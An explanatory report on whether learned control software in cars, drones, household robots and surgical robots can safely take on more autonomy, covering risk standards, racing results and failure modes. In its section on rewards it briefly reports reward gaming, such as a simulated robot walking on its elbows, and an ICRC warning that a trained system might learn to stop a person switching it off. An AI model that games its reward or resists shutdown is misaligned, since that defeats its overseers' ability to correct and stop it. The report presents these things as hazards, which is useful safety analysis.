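# Can machine learning in control software safely raise the autonomy tolerable for complex tasks?

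## What does it mean to say that a level of autonomy can be tolerated?

Control software decides how a machine acts on its sensor data. It holds airliners at altitude, brakes cars, steers drones and, in some weapons, selects targets. Engineers long wrote it as explicit rules. They now also use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself through examples or trial and error until it can perform a task. They use machine learning mostly where the surroundings vary too much for anyone to write out the rules.

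In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, gathered independent experts in Geneva to learn from civilian machines what human control over weapons would require. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), it observed that people tolerate less autonomy, and need more direct control, as a task or its surroundings grow more complex. This is especially true of safety-critical tasks, where a failure could kill or injure people or damage property. The ICRC added that developers are trying to raise this limit on autonomy, partly through machine learning, so that machines can do more complex tasks in more complex places on their own.

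The observation is a generalisation about practice, and it fitted what was in service in 2019, when civilian robots mostly did simple jobs in simple places. Tolerable autonomy here means the most a machine may do without human intervention before people judge the remaining risk unacceptable for that task and place. This limit depends on judgement as well as measurement, so it can move without any change in the machine's abilities. For example, a factory can let a robot arm swing heavy loads with nobody steering it because the arm is in a cage and must stop at once if a person steps inside.

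### How control software works

The ICRC describes an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. "Thinking" here means only computation. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, control software processes the data and selects an action, and motors or brakes carry it out without further human intervention. The sensors then register the new situation, and the loop repeats.

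In rule-based control, programmers fix the link between input and output at the design stage. Many air defence systems work this way. When the sensors detect an incoming object, the software fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set limits. Anyone with the source code can work out the response to a given input. More elaborate programs start from a goal, such as a destination, and compute a route from a map and sensor readings, but they still follow a procedure that people wrote.

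A learned controller gets its behaviour wholly or partly from training. The trained part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A policy is the function that maps what the machine observes to what it does. In supervised learning, people label examples, such as pictures with and without a pedestrian, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors on them. Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The developer defines a reward, the program acts, usually in a simulation, and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that collects more reward over time. The ICRC compares this to a drop of water that lands on top of an unknown mountain and will end up in the lake below, though nobody can say by what route.

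Developers usually stop the training before they release the system, since learning during use introduces more errors. They also tend to combine learned networks and written rules in one machine. In 2019, for example, self-driving cars generally used learned networks to interpret camera images and written rules to decide how to respond. Learned control therefore has to be assessed separately for each part of a car, and so does autonomy.

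### Autonomy belongs to a function

A person can control a machine in several ways. Under direct control, the operator commands its functions continuously, on the spot or by remote link. Under shared control, the operator handles some functions and the machine handles others. For example, an armed drone may fly and navigate by itself while a remote operator chooses the target and fires. Under supervisory control, the machine performs the task while a person watches and can intervene. Operators of spacecraft and deep-sea robots often use supervisory control because their signals take too long to arrive for closer control. Supervisors need enough foresight to know when to step in, and they are prone to trust the machine too much.

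The drone is autonomous in flight but not in targeting, so "is it autonomous?" has no single answer. A landmine, by contrast, cannot move, but it "selects" and attacks its victim with no human involved. Its mechanism is extremely simple, so a system's autonomy does not show how sophisticated it is. The ICRC also found no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems, and noted that engineers once called aircraft autopilots intelligent but now class them as automated.

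For road vehicles the common scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine set it out in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025):

- Level 0: the human does all the driving, perhaps with aids such as anti-lock brakes.
- Level 1: the car controls either steering or speed, as in adaptive cruise control.
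- Level 2: the car controls both under specific conditions, and the driver must stay engaged.
- Level 3: the car handles all driving tasks in certain conditions, and the driver may disengage but must take over on request.
- Level 4: the car needs no human at all within a predefined domain.
- Level 5: the car drives in all conditions.

The "domain" at Level 4 is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. In the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), these conditions include limits on geography, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A vehicle that reaches the edge of its domain needs a fallback, such as a controlled stop.

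The levels rank vehicles by what they leave to the human, not by skill. A shuttle that drives slowly around one business park with nobody aboard is at Level 4, while a car that handles most of a country's motorways under an attentive driver's supervision is at Level 2. A company can therefore reach a higher level by narrowing the domain until the task is easy. Raising the autonomy tolerable for *complex* tasks requires keeping the domain wide, and developers want machine learning for wide domains.

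### Reliability, predictability and the autopilot

Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended, and engineers measure it by how often it fails. Predictability is how well one can foresee what the system will do. In the narrow sense, this means knowing how it works internally; in the broad sense, it means knowing what will result from using it in a particular place.

The ICRC uses the landmine to distinguish reliability from predictability in the narrow and broad senses. A mine may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, which makes it highly reliable. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, because its process is completely transparent. But it is very unpredictable in the broad sense, because whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. The resulting harm to civilians led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

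Simple, legible rules are not enough to make a machine fit to operate unsupervised, because much of the uncertainty comes from its surroundings. Machine learning adds uncertainty of the narrow kind, because the developer does not know exactly what the network has learned. It could also reduce uncertainty of the broad kind, if a controller that can handle more situations produces fewer surprises on the street. Much of the case for learned control depends on this trade-off. It could be reasonable, since people already tolerate human drivers, whose internal processes nobody can inspect either, but they do so after long experience of how human drivers behave, and a new controller has no such record.

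The history of the autopilot shows that the autonomy people will tolerate depends heavily on the surroundings. Regulators accepted autopilots long before self-driving cars, even though an airliner may carry hundreds of people and, unlike a car, cannot pull over when its software fails. Airspace is less complex than a street and varies less, which the ICRC gives as one reason why engineers can establish an autopilot's reliability and predictability much more easily. The autopilot's task is also narrow. Aviation rules forbid it to create hazardous deviations from the flight path and require that each pilot have a control that disengages it quickly. On the road, a person who must take over may have no time to brake, and even an emergency stop can cause a crash if the car is travelling fast on a busy highway.

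The National Academies describe the same contrast in terms of closed and open worlds. Engineers can fully map and model a closed world, and written rules can cover it well. An open world keeps presenting obstacles and road conditions that nobody listed, and vehicles that behave in ways nobody modelled. According to the Academies, a key reason developers consider machine learning for safety-critical systems is that they want those systems to operate flexibly in open worlds.

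### How regulators put a number on "tolerable"

Engineers define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a specified context, and the National Academies stress how much it depends on that context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use. The Wright brothers accepted a risk that no airline passenger would accept now. People get hurt if the level is set too high, but the Academies warn that setting it too low hinders innovation.

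The word "tolerable" came into British regulation through nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE later remarked that this use of "tolerable" was new.

HSE generalised the idea in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into three regions. At the top are unacceptable risks, which HSE rules out whatever the benefits, save in exceptional cases. At the bottom are broadly acceptable ones, which people treat as trivial in daily life. Between them lie the tolerable risks, which people bear for the sake of a benefit, on condition that somebody has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews them from time to time. For the risk of death to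 an individual, HSE draws the lines as follows:

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for members of the public exposed in the wider interest of society | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These limits are guidelines, and HSE concedes that the upper ones "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. Public concern also often decides the outcome before the numerical limits apply. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is within the broadly acceptable region, but it still drew firm enforcement because careless landlords were putting tenants at risk.

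Aviation sets limits on equipment failures rather than on the risk to a person. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets a lower permitted probability for failures with worse consequences. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must have an average probability per flight hour on the order of one in a billion or less.

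The figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways of failing catastrophically and shared the allowance out equally:

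10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA says explicitly that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the target is not enough, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, however low its calculated probability. A favourable calculation is also not accepted if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

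For road vehicles, the usual phrase is "no unreasonable risk". In the 2022 text of its rules, the European Commission defined an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. A footnote suggested a figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on then-current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure was only indicative, and manufacturers could base their case on other measures.

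In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the human benchmark as a "competent and careful" driver and says the rules apply to Level 3 and above. The manufacturer uses a safety case to argue that its system meets these requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

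This driver is only loosely defined. A proposal for official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats "competent and careful" as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. The proposal allows comparing the system with data on a reference group of drivers or examining its behaviour in particular situations, and does not presume that either approach is better. An earlier UN rule for Level 3 systems on motorways was more definite. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the rule supplies two driver models for three types of event, which separate the crashes the system must avoid from those it need not.

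### One vehicle, several verdicts

These standards measure different things, so one machine can pass some and fail others. A hypothetical driverless taxi service that caused one death per ten million hours of operation would only just meet the European Commission's indicative figure.

HSE's limits can be applied to robot taxis, although they were not written for them. In the worst case, where every death is a passenger's, somebody who rides for an hour every day runs a yearly risk of 365 in ten million, or about 1 in 27,000. That is tolerable, provided that the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. If a cheap extra sensor would halve the risk, the operator ought to fit it, even though the service already meets the European figure. Somebody who rides in the same taxi for only ten hours a year runs a yearly risk of one in a million, the level at which HSE would call it broadly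 acceptable.

Suppose that a fifth of the deaths have one cause: the vision network fails to recognise a stationary lorry, and the crash kills both occupants. Such a crash happens once per hundred million hours, so it barely changes the overall average. By the aviation standard, however, it is a catastrophic failure condition ten times more frequent than the target allows, and if the network's mistake is enough on its own to cause the crash, it probably breaks the rule against single failures too. The Concorde regulators allowed the same overall rate, one per ten million hours, for all catastrophic system failures together, although they were counting crashes and the Commission was counting deaths. The main difference is that the aviation standard also limits each failure condition separately, so the popular idea that aviation is simply a hundred times stricter is wrong.

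Whether the taxi is safer than a human driver depends on which drivers it is compared with. If all the drivers in the city, including drunk and exhausted ones, cause 1.5 deaths per ten million hours, the taxi is safer than they are. If the careful ones cause only 0.5, it is twice as dangerous as a careful driver and fails the new UN test. The lorry crash could make the taxi fail even if its average were excellent, because an attentive person would nearly always have braked, and a manufacturer that judges its system by behaviour in particular situations would have to count that crash as preventable. A defender of the taxi can reply that it replaces the city's actual drivers and that a ban would lead to more deaths. That is a serious argument, but more crash data will not settle it, because it depends on whether society owes people fewer deaths overall or protection from deaths that ordinary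 competence would have prevented.

All of these verdicts assumed that the death rate was known. For a real learned controller it has to be estimated, which is hard. The National Academies point out that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, while critical subsystems in other fields reach failure rates below one in a billion. They consider that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets errors per picture against failures of a whole subsystem. A car's camera records the same pedestrian in many frames, and a second sensor may detect what the first one missed. Still, a network's test score is weak evidence of the safety of the vehicle around it, and the network's own confidence is even weaker evidence. The ICRC gives the example of software that labels an object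 "94% pedestrian", and asks whether 99.9% would be enough and how anyone could be certain of having reached it.

Whether machine learning can safely raise tolerable autonomy therefore depends on whether learning makes the machine perform better in complex surroundings, where written rules fall short, and on whether anyone can know that it performs well enough before it is deployed among people who never agreed to the experiment. One can be true without the other. A learned controller might be ten times safer than a careful driver, but people could not responsibly tolerate it if nobody could show this when deciding whether to deploy it.

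## What can learned control software do that written rules cannot?

Programmers can write a good rule when they can list the situations it must cover and measure the quantities it refers to. An air defence system can fire by rule because radar measures the speed and trajectory of an incoming object. Few of the things that matter on a street can be measured so directly. A camera image is a large grid of numbers, none of which stands for "pedestrian". A programmer who defines pedestrians by their outline will soon have to add exceptions for people who push bicycles, carry umbrellas or stand half hidden behind a van.

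The number of possible situations also grows too quickly for anyone to list them all. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a junction, such as whether it is raining or whether the traffic lights work, combine in more than a million ways. Programs that plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal ease the problem, since nobody has to write a response to each combination. But they rely on a model of the world that people wrote, and they do badly where the model is wrong.

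In drone racing, engineers can test learned controllers and written rules on the same task. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned controller with traditional methods that plan a path and then follow it. With simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, the traditional methods did as well or better. Their performance collapsed when those assumptions failed, and methods that relied on a path computed in advance were especially sensitive. Learning helped most with effects that the engineers had not modelled, which are common in complex surroundings.

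### Where learning enters

Developers can use learning at several points between the sensors and the motors, and the gains are clearest in perception. According to the National Academies, error rates on the ImageNet test fell from 26 per cent to below 3 per cent once networks learned which visual features to use, a choice engineers had previously made by hand.

A car must also predict where everyone else on the road will be in a few seconds. That depends partly on physics and partly on social convention, for example when a driver at a side road decides whether to pull out. Networks trained on recorded traffic can learn such habits without anyone writing them as rules. Planning, in which the machine chooses its own path, still relied mostly on written rules in 2019.

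A modular driving system divides the work among separate components. The perception component lists objects with their positions and speeds, the prediction component adds their likely paths, the planner picks a route between the objects, and a controller turns the route into steering and braking. Any component may be learned or written by hand. An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

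Engineers can log and read what passes between modules. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The perception system had switched between labeling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Investigators could trace the fault to perception because the software gave each object an explicit label.

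Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for keeping such explicit descriptions, because safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them. An engineer can check "stay two metres from cyclists" against a list of cyclists and their positions, but not against the unlabelled numbers inside a network. In an end-to-end system, engineers can examine the training data, the input images and the output command. They can also replay a scene with the cyclist moved and see whether the command changes. Some designs also display the objects that the network appears to have detected, but the steering may depend on something else.

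Modular systems are only partly open to inspection. An engineer can see that the perception network labelled a lorry as sky, but not why. Information is also lost when one module passes results to another, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If the perception module puts the probability that a shape is a child at 60 per cent but passes on only "child" or "no child", the planner cannot take that uncertainty into account. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in the racing-drone software they developed at Delft University of Technology. Its control network treats the drone's estimated position as exact, although the estimate is always somewhat uncertain. They suggest training vision and control together to address this.

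A planned path is also a boundary of this kind. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) attributes much of reinforcement learning's advantage over traditional control to not having a planned path, which leaves the controller freer to respond to disturbances. Features that make a machine easier to inspect can therefore make it perform worse, so a developer has to decide how much performance to give up for easier inspection.

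### Training a policy in simulation

Reinforcement learning involves so many failures that developers do most of it in simulation, where crashes do no damage. Kaufmann and colleagues trained their racing drone, Swift, this way.

The developers begin by defining the reward. Swift's policy earned reward for approaching the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, since the drone located itself partly by the gates it detected. In simplified form, with *d* as the distance to the centre of the next gate:

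reward at step *t* = (*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ) + bonus for keeping the gate in view

Developers usually subtract a penalty for crashing as well. Writing a reward that produces the intended behaviour is harder than it looks, and mistakes in the reward are a common cause of failure.

The simulator then flies the drone with an untrained network, which crashes almost at once. After each batch of flights, the algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. It takes future rewards into account by maximising the expected value of a discounted sum:

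*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less than earlier ones. A policy trained this way will give up some time now to gain more later. On Swift's track, the hardest manoeuvre was a dive through one gate and back through another below it. Human pilots were faster at the beginning and end of the manoeuvre, but Swift was faster overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the policy optimised over a longer stretch of track, while human pilots plan only about one gate ahead.

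A policy that flies well in simulation may crash in reality, because the simulated air, motors and cameras differ from the real ones. In 2019 the ICRC listed this "sim-to-real" problem among the major difficulties of reinforcement learning. Swift's developers dealt with it by making the simulator more realistic. They flew the drone round the real track while external cameras measured its exact position, and recorded how far its movements and its own position estimates differed from the simulation. They then added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further.

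The Delft team instead trained its policy on simulated drones that differed in thrust, drag, motor response and other properties. For most of its networks, it varied most of these properties by 40 or 50 per cent. A policy that can fly all these drones cannot depend on the exact properties of any one of them, and the real drone is likely to fall within the range. During the team's fastest lap, some forces and motor speeds differed by more than 30 per cent from the simulator's standard values, and the drone still finished. The network that flew this lap is tiny by current standards, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons. It runs on a small onboard chip and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second.

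Bahnam and colleagues found that simulation closely predicted the drone's real completion times but predicted its real crash rates less well. The simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors that the drone made when it located itself from camera images, and those errors sometimes caused crashes. Developers who can use simulation to predict a machine's performance may therefore still be unable to predict how often it will fail.

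### Racing against human champions

In 2019 the two best teams in AlphaPilot, the leading autonomous drone race, took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the track. Three years later Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and two from being slower.

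Swift and the human pilots had different advantages in the match. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's. Swift also needed conditions to stay as they had been in training. Its developers warned that a change in lighting could make it fail, and the National Academies note that human champions easily beat learned racing drones after small changes to the track.

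A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of the laboratory's advantages. The organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and the track, and banned external position tracking, so each drone had to navigate with one camera and its motion sensors. The Delft drone beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament, flying at up to 100 kilometres per hour. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, while its opponents in both races failed to finish. In the final, neither drone recorded a finishing time. The two human pilots who had lost their semi-finals raced each other and finished in 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. The Delft drone was clearly faster, but crashes also decided much of the tournament.

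The drone still relied on a map of the gates and on their rectangular shape. It also could not detect other aircraft, and in a separate race between four autonomous drones it flew into a competitor.

The human pilots won the next contest in the series. In January 2026 a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, according to DRONELIFE's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). It then lost 5–4 to Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* says Kim often let the drone lead early, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race, it clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that lighting the drone had not been trained on and turbulence from a nearby drone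 could both disrupt its flight, and that in real races "you only discover the problems after the flight". In a race between four autonomous drones at the same event, only one completed the track cleanly.

A newer competition, the AI Grand Prix, tests how well such software copes with an unfamiliar track. The defence company Anduril founded it, and about 3,000 teams entered the virtual qualifying rounds. Georgia Tech's *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* explains that the qualifiers flew physical drones in the competition for the first time in California in September 2026. Nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports that one team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate and broke apart. A Czech team programmed its drone to find one gate, pass through it carefully and only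 then look for the next. It came ninth of fifteen and reached the final.

In 2019 the ICRC judged that reinforcement learning had achieved limited success in robots meant to explore unknown environments, especially on complex tasks. Since then, racing policies trained in simulation have gone from losing badly to human pilots to beating champions using a single camera. Most of this progress took place on tracks that the developers had mapped, with one kind of obstacle and no bystanders. Because a racetrack is close to a closed world, these victories show that learned control can be very skilful, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would cope on a street.

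### Robots that follow instructions

Homes are much less orderly than racetracks, and cloth, food and clutter are harder to simulate than a drone in flight. Developers of household robots therefore often use imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A network then learns to produce the recorded movements from the images. Developers don't have to devise a reward, but small mistakes can carry the robot into positions that no demonstrator reached, where its training helps little.

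A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes instructions in ordinary language. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large numbers of images and texts, so it can link the word "towel" to what towels look like. They then train it on recorded robot movements. The network receives the latest camera images and a spoken or typed instruction, such as "put the bread on the plate", and outputs a short series of arm and gripper movements. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images. The same network can attempt many tasks that programmers would otherwise have to code separately. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) learned from more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement.

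The success rates of these models depend heavily on the test. π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025 for use in homes absent from its training data, is often used as a baseline. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), it succeeded in 96.9 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, but in only 41.4 per cent on RoboCasa, which simulates kitchen work. Xiaomi's model later reached 74.5 per cent on RoboCasa and 57.4 per cent on its broader successor, RoboCasa365. On seven tasks with real robots in *LM-X* (2026), π0.5 had a success rate of 36.4 per cent, even after extra training on each task. That figure comes from the developers of a competing model, which had a success rate of 73.5 per cent.

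The table below includes three more tests. *NF-VLA* (2026) used LIBERO. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) and *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) used real robots, partly in situations that differed from training (distribution shift).

| Test | Conditions | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NF-VLA* | Simulated tabletop tasks | 2,000 | 98.35% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Real robot, short familiar tasks | 10 per task | 92.5% |
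| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Real robot, longer tasks under distribution shift | 10 per task | 82.5%, with credit for partly finished tasks |
| *LM-X* | Real robots, after training on each task | 140 | 73.5% |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | Real robot, eight tasks under distribution shift | 120 | 27% |

The tasks, robots and scoring differ, so the table does not rank the models. *Beyond Data Scaling*, however, used the same tests to compare a model with extra robot training to one without it. The extra training raised success on short familiar tasks from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, and the score on longer tasks under distribution shift from 47.5 to 82.5 per cent. The gain was larger in less familiar conditions, which is what developers hope for from learning, although with ten attempts per task, chance could have affected the results considerably.

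In *VLA-REPLICA*, four of the eight tasks required the robot to count, for example by pressing a button a given number of times. The robot succeeded in only 6 of 60 attempts at these, compared with 26 of 60 at the others, which included folding a towel and putting bread on a plate. An ordinary program can count button presses with a line or two of code, but nobody has found a short rule for folding a towel. Learned and written control are good at different things, which is a reason to combine them.

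### Gallbladder surgery

Surgery involves soft, variable tissue, and mistakes have severe consequences. The National Academies found that developers mostly apply machine learning to single parts of an operation, such as identifying organs or suturing a cut, and that safety typically depends on expert supervision.

In 2025 Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University automated a longer sequence, the stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery attached to the organ. *SRT-H* describes a robot that learned the stage's 17 tasks by imitation. One network used camera images to issue instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when a movement had gone wrong, and a second network turned the instructions into movements. The robot completed the stage on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which had appeared in its training, and corrected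 its own mistakes without human help.

The gallbladders came from pigs and lay outside the body, so the robot did not face bleeding or tissue that moves as the patient breathes. It also did not perform the whole removal. Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a robot that fails one procedure in five would still complete eight in a row about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). The experiment was still a real advance, because it showed that a learned controller could complete a long and delicate sequence and recover from some of its own errors.

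### From success rates to failure rates

Robotics researchers usually count successful attempts, while aviation regulators count failures per hour, so a comparison requires an assumption about how long an attempt takes. Suppose it takes one minute. The model in *NF-VLA*, which had the highest success rate in the table, failed in 33 of its 2,000 attempts:

33 ÷ 2,000 × 60 ≈ 1 failure per hour.

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is on the order of one per billion hours. The two rates differ by a factor of about a billion, so closing the gap would mean halving the failure rate roughly thirty times. On the same simulated test, the success rate rose from π0.5's reported 96.85 per cent to the new model's 98.35 per cent, which halved the failure rate about once.

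That comparison is too harsh, because failures such as dropping a mug rarely kill anyone. If only one failure in a million were fatal, the robot would cause one death per million hours, still ten times the European Commission's indicative figure for driverless vehicles and a thousand times the aviation limit. With the 26.5 per cent failure rate that *LM-X* recorded on real robots, the death rate would be about 160 times the European figure. The share of failures that are fatal depends on the task, and for a car on a motorway it would be far higher than one in a million.

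Racing drones fail even more often. The Delft team's most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights of about 23 seconds each, which amounts to five failures in some 16 minutes, or around 18 per hour. Most of these failures involved development work or hardware, and a racing team accepts crashes that an airline would not, so a slower and more cautious drone should fail much less often.

A safety-critical machine can get some of this reliability from outside its policy. Besides adding sensors, designers can narrow the operating domain to exclude the hardest situations and add a fallback that can turn many failures into harmless stops. Driverless taxis use all three, so their crash rates reflect the whole vehicle and the service around it, and can be far lower than the error rates of their neural networks.

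## How does learned control software fail?

Narrowing the operating domain or adding a fallback protects people mainly from failures that engineers have foreseen. Nobody can list every case where a learned controller will fail, but engineers can recognise the kinds of failure, because most follow from how training works.

### Unfamiliar and rare situations

Training fits a network to its examples. Engineers assume that when a new input lies between familiar ones, its output will lie between the familiar outputs too. The National Academies point out that safety depends on this assumption, which some algorithms have difficulty meeting. Distribution shift is dangerous because it can give the network inputs far from all its examples. Training has done little to determine the outputs for such inputs, but the network still produces them and the machine acts on them.

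The shift can arise because the training data left out part of the operating domain. A network that learned from clear pictures of stop signs has trouble with signs in harsh weather, and a robot that grasps objects well succeeds far less often when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. A simulator may also differ from reality, as the drone-racing teams found. Or the mix of situations may change, as when a veterans' hospital starts to use an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients.

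A change in how often different situations occur can raise the error rate even if the training data covered them all. Training usually minimises the average error, so it allows more mistakes in rare situations to get fewer in common ones. Suppose that a vision network makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of ordinary scenes and 20 per cent of snowy ones, and that one scene in a thousand is snowy. Its overall error rate is only 0.12 per cent. If the cars that use it move to a city where one scene in twenty is snowy, the same network's error rate rises to 1.1 per cent, about nine times as high.

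### Confident mistakes and misleading cues

A network that classifies objects usually divides 100 per cent among the categories it was trained on, so an object that belongs to none of them still gets a label, which can come with high confidence. The National Academies explain that such a network learns only the features it needs to tell its training categories apart. If wheels were enough to separate cyclists from pedestrians, the network might label a person in a wheelchair "98% cyclist", and the car would predict that the person will move at a cyclist's speed. The percentage only compares "cyclist" with the other categories and does not measure how familiar the picture is.

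Developers can adjust a network's confidence scores so that 99 per cent of the objects it labels with 99 per cent confidence are labelled correctly. The adjustment holds only in conditions that resemble the data used to make it. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness, because they also depend on the features that a network happened to learn.

Training also strengthens any cue that predicts the right label, even if it is unrelated to the object. One system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background. The ICRC describes a network trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or label an empty chair as a cat. Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose the problem because the test pictures usually come from the same collection and contain the same cue. Engineers can swap the backgrounds and see whether the labels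 change, but only if they already suspect the background.

People can also alter a network's inputs on purpose. A network combines weak evidence from many pixels, so changes too slight for a person to notice can add up to a different answer. Researchers have trained networks to resist such changes, with partial success. The National Academies found that accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of this resistance, had not risen much above 70 per cent.

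### Rewards that ask for the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning can also fail because the algorithm optimises the reward that the developer wrote, which may differ from what the developer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a well-known example, in which designers wanted a simulated six-legged robot to keep walking with broken legs or motors. They had a program search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that walking would be impossible if no foot ever touched the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

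The ICRC retells this as a warning about reinforcement learning. The original program used simulated evolution, which keeps varying the most successful candidates, but it had the same weakness. Its score covered speed and foot contact but did not require the robot to stay upright.

The elbow-walker did no harm, and its designers were looking for unusual gaits. A similar gap in a car's reward could hurt someone. Suppose a developer subtracts points for collisions and for hard braking, which is uncomfortable for passengers, but not for near misses. The highest-scoring policy may then be to pass very close to pedestrians at speed. If the developer responds with a huge penalty for any risk of collision, the best policy may be to stay parked. The ICRC also warns that an algorithm might learn to prevent a person from switching the machine off. This could happen because a machine that has stopped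 earns no more reward.

### Why small errors compound

Imitation learning avoids the problem of writing a reward, but its mistakes can feed on one another. Suppose that a network imitates a human driver and makes ten decisions a second. In the situations that the driver met, it makes a mistake with probability *e* = 0.01 at each step. Over ten seconds it takes *T* = 100 steps. If every mistake costs one step and has no consequences, the expected cost is:

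*e* × *T* = 0.01 × 100 = 1 step.

In reality a mistake may carry the car slightly towards the kerb, where the human driver never went. The examples do not cover that position, so another mistake becomes more likely and may carry the car further out. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs 100 steps, a mistake at the second costs 99, and so on. Adding these up gives:

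*e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *e* × *T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 50 steps.

The sum is a little too high, because a car can make its first mistake only once. The probability that the first mistake has happened by step *t* is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over all 100 steps shows that the car spends about 37 of them off course on average, even though the network's error rate in familiar situations is still 1 per cent.

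*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general upper limit on cost as *e* × *T*². Here that limit is 100, which is uninformative because a run of 100 steps cannot cost more than 100. The square matters because it lets cost grow quickly on longer runs. With *e* = 0.001, the worst-case cost is about 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, nearly four times as much for a run twice as long.

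Ross and colleagues reduce the problem with a method they call DAgger, which trains the network on situations its own mistakes lead to. The network first learns from a recording of an expert driving. It then drives, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it gets into. The developers add these answers to the data, retrain the network and repeat the process. The training data then include what to do near the kerb if the network has driven there.

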